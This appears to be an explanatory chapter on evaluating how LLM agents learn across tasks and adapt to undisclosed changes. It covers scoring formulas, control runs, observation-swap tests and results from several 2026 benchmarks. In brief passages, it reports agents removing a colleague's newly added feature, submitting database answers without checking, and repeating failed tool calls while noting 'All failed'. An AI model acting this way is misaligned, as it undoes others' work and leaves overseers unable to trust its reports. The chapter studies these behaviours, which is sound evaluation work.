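The most useful method is to swap agents partway through, which separates gathering information from using it. One agent plays the first few tasks, and another inherits the full record and plays the rest. Suppose agent A earns 2.0 points on the later tasks after its own early play and 3.5 after agent B's, while agent B earns 2.5 after A's early play and 4.0 after its own. Having B play the early tasks adds 1.5 points regardless of which agent continues, but having B play the later tasks adds only 0.5. B's advantage therefore comes mainly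 from finding useful information. In the actual tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed even with simple patterns, either because they didn't look for one or because they found it and didn't use it reliably.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, instead define learning by comparing an agent's success over a whole sequence of tasks with that of the same agent without memory. They score the agent on each new task before letting it learn from that task. Both versions see the tasks in the same order, so harder tasks at the end don't distort the comparison. Using the whole sequence also captures early learning that a comparison of first and last tasks would miss.

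The experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or querying one database. The agent could keep records of past attempts in its context (the text the model receives), update the model's weights by reinforcement learning, or do both.

| How the agent adapts | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
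| Context only, best method | 49.4% |
| Both, best method | 51.6% |

The small advantage of combining the two methods is uncertain because the standard errors for the last two rows are 1.0 and 1.3 points. Updating the weights also makes the agent at the end of the sequence a different model from the one at the start.

With past attempts in its context, the agent looked up documentation and searched its surroundings less often, which suggests that it was reusing what it knew. It also skipped useful checks. By the end of one database sequence, it submitted an answer in all 16 attempts without first running a query, and all 16 were wrong. Agents that also updated their weights checked their work more often. Taking fewer steps can therefore be a sign of learning or carelessness, and the success rate alone may not show which.

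### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players receive no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. Its score measures how few actions the agent needs. For each level the agent completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. The human figure is the median among first-time players. Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Levels the agent doesn't complete score 0. The total is the average over all games.

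Suppose the human figures for a three-level game are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent takes 20, 20 and 25. Its level scores are 0.25, 1 and 1.15, with the last reduced from 1.44 by the limit. The game score is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.15)/6, or 0.95. The slow first level lowers the game score only a little, which suits a test of learning because the agent needs time to explore.

ARC Prize used to take the human figure from the second-best player and now takes it from the median player. It also raised the maximum from 1.0 to 1.15. If the second-best player takes 10 actions and the median player takes 20, an agent that takes 20 would score 25% under the old rules and 100% under the new ones. Anyone comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore needs to state which rules apply.

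How much an agent can remember between actions has a large effect on its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that kept this reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting with hidden reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

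Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the second approach. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents did not train on the test games but kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, which they consulted as they played.

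These scores leave little room to compare the best agents, so ARC-AGI-3 now has a ceiling problem of its own.

### Counting the cost of learning

Which of two agents learns faster can depend on whether we count episodes or actions. Suppose one agent asks Chloe many questions in each episode and works out her rule after two episodes and 24 actions. Another asks few questions in each episode and takes four episodes but only 16 actions. The first agent learns faster per episode but slower per action.

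The Learn2Play Bench results show the same effect for tokens and money. The last two columns of the table give the learning gain divided by the average number of tokens used, or money spent, per episode.

| Model in OpenCode | Gain | Tokens per episode | Cost per episode | Gain per million tokens | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.2 | 0.51 million | $0.225 | 49 | 112 |
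| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.0 | 0.27 million | $1.06 | 85 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 0.23 million | $0.021 | 64 | 700 |

Qwen 3.8 Max leads on gain, Claude Opus 5.5 on gain per token and DeepSeek V4 Pro on gain per dollar. But ratios like these favour agents that use few tokens or little money, even when they learn little. GPT-5 Mini would beat all three on both ratios, although it had the lowest scores and the smallest gain of the eleven models. It is more useful to fix a token or dollar budget and compare the scores the agents reach, or to fix a target score and compare how many tokens or dollars each agent needs to reach it.

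Token counts also don't reliably predict cost. Claude Opus 5 used more tokens per episode in Claude Code than in OpenCode (0.71 million against 0.54 million) but cost about a quarter as much ($0.65 against $2.57). This is probably because more of the input in Claude Code came from the cache, which providers charge less for.

In the same cost data, Kimi K3 read 1.26 million tokens per episode with full records and 0.38 million with Reflexion's short lessons. Using full records instead of short lessons raised the cost of an episode from $0.30 to $0.59 and the gain from 14.8 to 16.9 points.

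ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning or tool calls that leave the game unchanged, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each move without adding to its action count. Astra needed fewer actions than most people, but its run at the highest reasoning setting with hidden reasoning preserved cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,350 attempts. More reasoning doesn't always raise the total cost. In the scaffold that kept only written notes, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 without reasoning and 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest setting.

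Observations are often the scarce resource in laboratory work, so *Introducing LEAPBench* counts proposed experiments, each of which returns one result. Episodes are the natural unit when each attempt affects a customer, and regret is especially useful in that case because it adds up the harm done while the agent is still learning. Hours matter when there is a deadline, but they also depend on how fast the model's server responds. A tester who logs experiments, episodes and hours can plot the same scores against each one, and readers can choose the unit that matters to them.

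## Testing the response to a change during the task

An agent that improves over repeated attempts has learned how its surroundings work, but those surroundings can change. To see how the agent copes, a tester lets a strategy succeed for a while and then changes a condition without telling the agent. The tester records how long the agent takes to notice the problem, find the cause and switch to a strategy that works.

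Suppose the agent books one meeting a day with Chloe for 20 days in a single session. For the first 10 days, Chloe declines any meeting that starts on the hour, and the agent learns to propose times like 10:30. From day 11, she accepts starts on the hour and declines starts on the half-hour, but nobody tells the agent about the change.

### Choosing and checking the change

The change has to make the old plan fail but leave another way to do the task. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents with changes such as a colleague's edit or a revised goal. They accepted a scenario only if a repair that ignored the change failed and two different repairs that accounted for it passed.

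Even so, all 17 agents failed on two of the twelve kinds of change: a tool or session that began to work differently, and evidence that went out of date. Strict grading may explain part of this. In one run, the agent's code passed the original tests, but the run was marked as failed because the agent hadn't rechecked a source after its last edit and had edited more than the rules allowed. Since every agent scored zero in these two categories, the results there can't show which agent adapts best.

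The grader also has to check that the agent kept still-valid work. In another case, the agent removed a feature that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed.

Huang and colleagues made each change at nine different points in the run. GPT-6 Astra's score was 20 percentage points lower for late changes than for early ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was 3 points higher. Testing a change at only one point could therefore give a misleading comparison of the models.

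### Detection, recovery and the recovery score

In the booking example, the agent's log after the change might read as follows:

| Day | First proposal | Chloe's answer | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10:30 | Declines | None |
| 12 | 9:30 | Declines | Chloe used to accept times like this; perhaps she is now busy in the mornings |
| 13 | 14:30 | Declines | The time of day isn't the reason; she may now refuse half-hours |
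| 14 to 20 | On the hour | Accepts | None |

Time to detection runs from the first observation affected by the change to the first sign that the agent has noticed something wrong. Here the agent detects the change on the second booking but gives the wrong cause, then finds the right one on the third. If the agent's reasoning isn't visible, the tester can treat the first action that differs from an unchanged run as the sign of detection.

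Time to recovery is measured up to the start of a lasting return to good results, such as the first of three successes in a row, so that one lucky booking doesn't count as recovery. In the booking example, the agent recovers on the fourth booking.

Some runs never recover, and leaving them out of the average can make the worse agent look better. Suppose one agent recovers on the fourth booking in all ten runs. Another recovers on the second booking in three runs and never in the other seven. Averaging only the recoveries makes the second agent look twice as fast. The share of runs that have recovered by each booking is a better measure.

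The recovery score measures how much of the available benefit the agent obtained:

recovery score = (agent's points − points for never noticing) / (informed agent's points − points for never noticing)

Suppose each accepted first proposal earns 2 points. An informed agent earns 20 points over the ten days after the change. An agent that never notices earns 4, because on two days the only common gap starts on the hour. The tested agent succeeds on seven days and earns 14, so its score is (14 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 10/16, or 0.63.

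The informed agent should be the same agent with a note describing the change, because otherwise the score also reflects differences in general skill. A negative score means the agent did worse than if it had kept its old plan. The score is unstable when the change hardly matters. For example, if the old plan still earned 18 points, a single booking would move the score from 0 to 1.

### Control runs and false alarms

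An agent can get a respectable recovery score without noticing the change. If it chose at random between the hour and the half-hour whenever both were free, it would earn 12 points on average after the change, for a score of 0.5. A control run with the same calendars and Chloe's original rule would identify this agent, because it would earn 8 points on average, while an agent that kept its successful plan would earn 16.

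The fairest control starts from the same point as the changed run. Huang and colleagues saved each agent's history and files partway through a task, then resumed the task from that point twice, once with the change and once without. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged runs and 25% of the changed ones. Without the control, a tester might blame the change for all the failures in the changed runs, although a third of the unchanged runs failed too. The model's random choices can still differ between the two runs, so the comparison needs many pairs.

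A second control adds noise but leaves the rule unchanged. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents had to work out which objects activate a detector. In one condition the rule changed without notice, and in another the rule stayed the same but the correct objects occasionally failed to activate the detector. An agent that abandons its theory after one failure would do well in the first condition and badly in the second.

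Noise forces a trade-off between missed changes and false alarms. Suppose Chloe declines 20% of good proposals for unrelated reasons, and a real change raises that rate to 60%. The agent abandons its plan after a fixed number of refusals in a row. The table shows the results over ten bookings.

| Refusals in a row before switching | False alarm when nothing has changed | Real change missed |
|---|---|---|
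| 1 | 89% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% |

The best rule depends on how serious each mistake is. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off for software that monitors groups of learning agents. When the software was set to detect changes earlier, it also raised many more alarms before any change had happened.

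An agent that can check its evidence may be able to reduce both errors. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which 14 models received plausible but false results from their tools. On average, they adopted false web search results 68% of the time. Prompting the models to verify results lowered this rate, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Checking takes extra steps, so testers should also report how many it adds.

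### AdaExploreBench: probing, noticing and deciding

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how agents gather evidence, recognise a change and make decisions. In one task, the agent plans factory production and chooses how strongly to intervene in each work order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the work elsewhere. Each order comes with eight figures, but only three matter. The agent has to find out which three, and whether a high value calls for stronger or weaker action.

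The test has 256 episodes, each with 12 batches of eight decisions. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see how well every action would work. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, and another factor reverses its effect.

Wang and colleagues report these measures, among others:

- Probing is the number of distinct cases the agent invents.
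- Re-probing is the number of cases from before the change that the agent tries again afterwards.
- Change recognition compares the agent's description of the rule just before the change with its description at the end. An F1 score measures how well the differences match the three true ones: a factor removed, a factor added and a factor reversed.
- Calibrated accuracy is the value of the agent's decisions, rescaled so that random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%.

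| Model | Probes | Re-probes | Change recognition | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 10.3 | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 7.0 | 48% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 113 | 16.0 | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 5.5 | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 0.7 | 10% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13 | 0.1 | 10% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 1.0 | 14% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.2 | 6% | 8% |

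DeepSeek probed and re-probed the most, but recognised fewer changes than Gemini and made worse decisions. Forcing agents to probe more raised the average across seven models from 43 probes to 63 but did not improve calibrated accuracy, which fell by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points.

In one example from the logs, an agent gathered evidence of a change but didn't use it. The correct response to a rising production rate in the factory task had changed from weaker action to stronger action. GPT-6 Sol tried two cases that differed only in this figure, and the results suggested that stronger action was now correct, but its final description still gave the old direction. Agents in general identified 11% of such reversals, compared with 34% of the factors that were added or removed.

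The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 27 points of calibrated accuracy in the next batch. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their own earlier level.

In control episodes without the change, DeepSeek scored 14.7 points higher over the whole episode, but GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.6 points higher. GPT-6 Sol made 99 probes per episode with the change and 57 without it, so extra exploration may have made up for much of the loss. The two weakest models also lost less than a point, but only because they had learned too little for the change to lower their scores much.

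These controls don't measure how often agents report a change when none has occurred. Wang and colleagues asked for only one description of the rule in each unchanged episode, so there is no earlier description to compare it with. A tester could count these false alarms by asking for a description at the same two points in both kinds of episode.

### Terminal agents facing undisclosed changes

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of command-line tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same instructions and grader but different environments. Each model attempted every task five times. The models often failed when an assumption behind a successful run no longer held. The changed condition is present from the start of the run, so the test disrupts an approach that usually works rather than one the agent has just used successfully.

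A program based on GPT-5.5 made the changes. Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if the original solution failed, an adapted solution passed and GPT-5.5 solved the task at least once in eight attempts. These conditions help ensure the tasks are solvable, but they may favour GPT-5.5 in the comparison.

The table covers the 140 pairs in the largest set. A retry repeats a failed approach or changes it slightly while keeping the assumption that made it fail.

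| Model | Success, original task | Success, changed task | Changed runs with a retry | Chance that another retry follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 93% | 75% | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 74% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95% | 62% | 15% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 72% | 36% | 41% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 29% | 28% | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 65% | 24% | 28% | 35% |

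GPT-5.4 mini did better than Kimi 2.6 on the original tasks and much worse on the changed ones. It retried in slightly fewer runs than Kimi, but after one retry it was far more likely to retry again. A single retry can be sensible, since the fault may be temporary.

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it. Telling agents about the change recovered an average of 72% of the lost success, ranging from 59% to 82% depending on the model. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. The rest came from agents that failed even when they knew about the change.

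A model labelled the stages each run reached to find where agents got stuck. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 then found the cause in 79% of runs and successfully revised its approach in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok 4.20. Measuring only time to detection would miss most of this difference.

Two runs of GPT-5.4 mini responded differently to the same change. The task was to start a server, and the usual command for keeping it running in the background, nohup, no longer worked. Both runs received the error "Operation not permitted". In one, the agent read the log, started the server without nohup and checked that it responded. In the other, it kept trying commands that used nohup and failed all three tests.

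### Hidden rules and noisy observations

When outcomes are partly random, an agent can't tell from a single failure whether a rule has changed. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid game that poses this problem. The agent has to collect three keys and open a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it, and up to 20% of what it sees may be wrong.

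Some squares follow a hidden rule. Using one when the agent has plenty of energy produces a key half the time. Using one when the agent has little energy and there is a hazard next to the square produces another hazard. Otherwise, it produces nothing. Three uses in a row can produce no key because the agent's energy is low or because of bad luck, since even with plenty of energy there is a one in eight chance of getting no key in three uses. Conditions also shift every 25 steps, which can change how reliable the agent's moves are and how much energy they use.

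Five models each played 150 games, 50 on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid, 40% on the middle one and 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro won 50%, 28% and 38%. Qwen3 won only one of its 150 games. With 50 games, a success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the order of the stronger models is uncertain.

In further tests, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one difficulty at a time and found that more noise sometimes improved results. They suggest that moderate noise may help agents adapt. But each result comes from five games, and an agent with a 60% chance of winning each game would have an 8% chance of winning all five and a 9% chance of winning at most one.

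The game is a better test of how agents cope with change than of whether they notice it. The prompt includes a warning that the environment can shift, and the list of recent events can include the shift itself. A tester would have to remove both the warning and any mention of the shift from the list to measure detection.

### When a reliable tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, changed which tools worked in the middle of a session. The agents scheduled meetings using three groups of tools for finding a free time. All the tools did the same thing, but only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a bare failure message. The first group worked for 15 turns and the second for the next 25. Ye then copied each session into three branches. In one, the second group kept working. In another, the first group worked again. In the last, the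 third group worked for the first time.

The table covers four models with 16 original sessions each. A request counts as complete if the agent called at least one working tool from the three groups, consulted the other tools it needed and took no forbidden action. The last column is the share of periods after a branch, with or without a change, in which the agent used the same combination of groups on every turn.

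| Model | Calls to the working group, no change | Calls to the working group, third group | Requests completed, third group | Periods with one fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 87% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 40% | 66% | 50% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 39% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 had the least regular routine and completed the most requests. It usually called the working group along with others, which used extra calls but kept the task going. When the first group began to work again, GPT-5.5 sent 52% of its calls there, the same share as in the control branch, where nothing had changed. Without the control branch, this figure could be mistaken for a slow response to the change.

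Ye then told the agents to keep using the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after any failure. Ye scored the agents by multiplying the shares of calls to the working group after each branch or shift. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models' scores barely changed. The instruction suits this test because a failure always meant that the agent had chosen the wrong group. If tools in the working group also failed one time in five, an agent following the instruction would leave that group at least once in 89% of ten-call periods.

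### Telling perseverance from good consistency

Perseverance means continuing with a plan after the evidence no longer supports it. In one of Ye's sessions, DeepSeek used only the first group of tools from the start. When the third group became the one that worked, DeepSeek called two tools from the first group, noted "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email. It did the same for 25 turns, changing only the names and dates. This behaviour would get a perfect score on a measure of strategy consistency.

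Comparing changed runs with unchanged ones helps to distinguish an agent that has adapted from one that is stuck. Suppose that before Chloe's rule changes, two agents always propose the half-hour. One adapts and from then on always proposes the hour, while the other is stuck and keeps proposing the half-hour. Late in the changed runs, both are perfectly consistent. But the adapted agent's late proposals differ from those in its unchanged runs, while the stuck agent's are the same and now fail. If an agent's proposals are the same and still succeed, the change didn't affect the plan, so the run provides no evidence about adaptation.

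Returning to an old plan is perseverance only if the agent had settled on that plan. Ye counted an agent as settled if at least 80% of its relevant calls in the last five turns before the change went to the working group. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 sessions and Gemini in 10. When these agents failed to use the third group after it became the working one, they almost always went back to the second. MiMo had settled in only 2 of 16 sessions, so its failures mostly reflect difficulty finding a reliable routine.

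Agents can keep to an old plan even when the evidence of a change is clear. When Ye repeated some sessions with a clearer message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted better, though there were only four or five sessions per model. The earlier conversation may itself keep an agent on its old plan. Huang and colleagues gave five agents a notice of the change, then added a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. For four of the five agents, removing the conversation raised their success rate the most, but even with all three aids the agents succeeded on at most 18% of tasks.

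A tester can mark the first observation affected by the change in each log and read on from there. (Whether that observation caused the next decision needs a separate test.)

| What the log contains after that point | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same action keeps failing, with no attempt to find out why | Perseverance |
| The commands differ but rely on the same failed assumption | Perseverance that a comparison of commands would miss |
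| The agent states the correct cause, then repeats the old action | It understood the change but didn't revise its plan |
| One or two retries, then a check and a new approach | A reasonable test for a temporary fault |
| The agent uses the working method alongside others | Hedging, which may be worthwhile if extra calls are cheap and harmless |
| The agent had no settled method before the change | Failure to learn the original task, so the run can't show perseverance |

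## Checking whether an observation changed the decision

An agent that drops a failing plan may have responded to the error message or chosen differently by chance. A tester can't tell which from a single log, but can find out by stopping the agent just after an observation arrives, replacing the observation, and checking whether the next decision changes.

### The observation-swap test

Suppose the agent in the meeting task has read all three calendars and asked Ben which day suits him. The common gaps are still on Tuesday and Thursday, but in this version Ben can make only one of them. He replies either "Only Tuesday works for me" or "Only Thursday works for me". The test has four steps:

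1. Save the complete history up to and including Ben's reply.
2. Let the agent make its next decision many times from this history, starting afresh each time.
3. Replace Ben's reply with the other one, leave everything else as it was, and let the agent decide the same number of times.
4. Compare how often the agent chose each day.

Decisions made from the same history differ only because of randomness in the agent and the model's server. If swapping one reply for the other changes the decisions by more than this randomness would, the reply caused the difference. You can't tell this from logs of ordinary runs, because runs in which Ben gave different replies may already have differed in other ways.

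The agent must also reason again after each swap, as *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows. In its tests, small Qwen models decided whether to move log files, some of which were locked. Each pair of histories differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked, and never when it was locked. When the same prewritten reasoning was supplied for both histories, the model's decision differed in at most two pairs. A tester who swapped Ben's reply but kept the agent's reasoning about the original reply could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent ignores Ben.

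For the same reason, the safest observation to swap is the latest one, before the agent has written anything about it. If the tester swaps an older observation, the original may remain in the agent's notes, and the agent would then have two conflicting accounts of what Ben said.

As a control, the tester can replace the reply with one that has the same meaning, such as "Tuesday is the only day I can do". If this changes the decision as much as the real swap does, the agent is responding to the wording. The tester may also have to let each sample run for several steps, because an agent that checks for a free room before booking will take the same next action whichever day the reply names, even if it later books the right day.

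### Separating randomness from response

Entropy, which an earlier section used to measure how runs spread across strategies, can also measure the spread of a single decision. It then splits into two parts:

total variation = variation due to the observation + variation at a fixed observation

If A is the action and O is the observation, then H(A) = I(O; A) + H(A | O). The mutual information, I(O; A), is how much knowing the observation reduces uncertainty about the action.

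Suppose Ben's two replies are equally likely. One agent books Tuesday 90% of the time when only Tuesday works and 10% of the time when only Thursday works. Overall it books each day half the time, so its total variation is 1 bit. Once Ben's reply is known, the remaining variation is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are due to the reply. An agent that picks the day by flipping a coin also has a total variation of 1 bit, but none of it is due to the reply.

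| Agent | Books Tuesday when only Tuesday works | Books Tuesday when only Thursday works | Total variation | Due to the reply | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |

The reversed agent responds to Ben as strongly as the responsive one, but almost always books the wrong day. Mutual information can't distinguish them, so the tester must also measure how much the observation improved the decision:

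share of the benefit obtained = (agent's success − best success without the observation) / (best success with the observation − best success without it)

Without Ben's reply, no agent can do better than 50%. The responsive agent therefore scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8, and the reversed agent scores −0.8. The random and fixed agents both score 0. (Regret over a series of attempts adds up such losses across many decisions.)

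Mutual information also depends on how often each observation occurs. If Ben could make only Tuesday in just one case out of ten, the responsive agent's figure would fall from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, even though the agent would respond to each reply as before. Testers should report the frequencies they used, along with the plain percentages for each observation.

The percentage of runs in which an agent takes each action after each reply matters most when a rare action does serious harm. If an agent deletes a calendar 2% of the time after one reply and never after the other, the mutual information between reply and action is only 0.01 bits, because the measure doesn't depend on how harmful an action is.

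With few samples, estimates of mutual information are too high on average. With ten decisions after each reply, the estimate for the random agent would average about 0.04 bits, although the true value is 0. To see how large an estimate chance alone could produce, the tester can shuffle the replies among the recorded decisions many times and recalculate the estimate each time.

### Plasticity over a whole run

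Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend this idea from one decision to many. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and they measure it with a quantity called directed information:

plasticity = sum over all steps of I(observations so far; next action | earlier actions)

Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, given the agent's earlier actions. With one decision after one reply, the only term is the 0.53 bits calculated above.

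The formula takes earlier actions into account because actions and observations influence each other. Suppose an agent flips a coin to decide whether to message Ben or Chloe, then books Thursday whatever the reply. In its logs, the person who replied is always the person it messaged. This match is 1 bit of what Abel and colleagues call empowerment, the influence of actions on later observations. The agent's plasticity is 0 because the reply never affects the booking. A correlation between the actions and observations in a log would mix the two, since the total information they share is the sum of plasticity and empowerment.

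Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is 0 for an agent that always chooses in the same way or whose choices depend only on its own earlier actions. An agent with no randomness of its own can still have positive plasticity.

Every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, even an agent that visibly learns from its mistakes in a game with fixed rules. In such a game, the agent's actions fully determine what it observes, and plasticity measures only responses to observations that could have turned out differently. So if Ben gives the same reply in every run, repeating the test can't show how the agent would respond to a different reply. Swapping the observation makes it possible to test this.

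The definition takes the highest value over a chosen set of environments, so a plasticity figure means little unless the tester describes the set. Abel and colleagues also note that a similar definition could measure how observations affect an agent's memory or policy. That version would detect when an agent records Ben's reply but acts on it only later.

High plasticity is not a goal in itself, because the reversed agent and an agent that changes its plan after every irrelevant message both have it.

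### Reasoning that varies without responding

Splitting entropy in this way can also reveal a fault in an agent's written reasoning. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied agents during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. Researchers often monitor entropy during this training and take steady variety as a sign that the reasoning is healthy. The paper found that reasoning can stay varied while becoming much the same for every input, a fault it calls template collapse. An agent with this fault might write "I should check availability and pick a suitable time" in a dozen different wordings, whatever Ben had replied.

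To detect template collapse, the researchers sample reasoning for a batch of inputs and calculate the probability the model assigns to each sample given each input in the batch. Reasoning that responds to its input should be most probable given the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, guessing would identify the right one 1.56% of the time, so accuracy near that level indicates template collapse.

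One of the mutual information measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so more varied reasoning went with slightly worse performance. The mutual information measure is better suited to giving a warning than to ranking agents, because its correlation is only moderate and reasoning that merely repeated names from the input would also be easy to match to that input.

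Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the fault to tasks on which all of an agent's attempts earn about the same reward. These attempts provide little information about which reasoning works, so other parts of the training objective, which apply equally to every input, have more influence. Training mainly on tasks where rewards varied between attempts made the reasoning more dependent on the input and improved performance.

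The calculation needs the model's token probabilities. A tester who can't obtain them could give a second model several histories and one piece of reasoning, and ask which history the reasoning came from.

### Comparing runs that start from one history

Randomness at a fixed history can affect later actions as well as the next one. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, measure this effect over all the steps that follow. They start two independent runs from the same history and compare the actions step by step. A language model gives each pair of actions a distance d, which is 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear.

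divergence = average of (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9 and two runs end after three steps, with distances of 0, 0.5 and 1, their total is 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. The researchers also train a small network to predict the divergence from the history alone, so a developer can estimate at any step how far future runs will diverge.

A low divergence limits how much the agent's next actions can vary. If the divergence is 0.1 and the distances are accurate, at least 80% of those actions must be equivalent to one another.

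This measure covers only half of the swap test. An agent that books Thursday whatever Ben says has a divergence of 0. To cover the other half, the tester can compare runs that follow different replies. For the responsive agent, two runs choose different days 18% of the time after the same reply and 82% of the time after different replies. For the random agent, both figures are 50%.

Abichandani and colleagues rewarded low divergence when training small Qwen models on two sets of tool-use tasks. They then ran each model eight times on each of eight tasks per set. Average progress rose in all eight combinations of model and task set, and progress varied less between runs in seven of them. Variation relative to average progress fell by up to 51%.

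In the eighth combination, this relative variation rose by 14%. On one of its tasks, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 after training. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with three of eight runs succeeding before training and one of eight after. The runs became more alike because more of them failed, which is a risk of rewarding an agent only for consistency across runs.

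### From observation to decision

A swap test can show that an observation had no useful effect without showing why. To use an observation, the agent has to obtain it, change its belief by the right amount and act on the new belief. A tester can examine each step separately.

| Part of the process | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the observation | Insert it into runs in which the agent never asked for it | The agent does much better when the tester supplies it |
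| Changing the belief | Ask for a probability before and after the observation | The probability moves too little, too far or in the wrong direction |
| Acting on the belief | Compare the action with the best one given the stated probability | Another action has a clearly higher expected value |

Questions about what the agent believes should go to a separate copy of the run. Otherwise, the question and its answer become part of the history and may change what the agent does next.

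### Failing to look for information

Suppose the responsive agent asks Ben in only 30% of runs and otherwise picks a day at random. It then books correctly in 62% of runs (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%). It would still do well on a swap test that starts from Ben's reply, because that test covers only the runs in which it asked. The tester should therefore also report how often the agent reaches the history from which the test starts.

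*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the cost of not finding information from the cost of not using it. The method calculates the best return the agent could have earned from what it had discovered:

missing reward = (best possible return − best return from what the agent found) + (best return from what the agent found − actual return)

If the best possible return is 100, and an agent discovers enough to earn 70 but earns only 55, it loses 30 points through poor exploration and 15 through poor use of what it knows. Models with better language understanding and reasoning tended to explore better.

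*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (2026) counts both kinds of error from an agent's actions alone. The agents move around a grid they can only partly see and must discover which subtasks depend on which others. The researchers can generate maps that make either exploring or using knowledge harder. Even the strongest models struggled, and different models failed in different ways. Models that reason before acting did better, and small changes to the scaffold substantially improved exploration and the use of knowledge.

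Many agents settle on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose which of two other agents to delegate work to, 50 times in each of 30 runs. One of the two was better. A standard formula that gives a bonus to rarely tried options mostly chose the better agent. The language models usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

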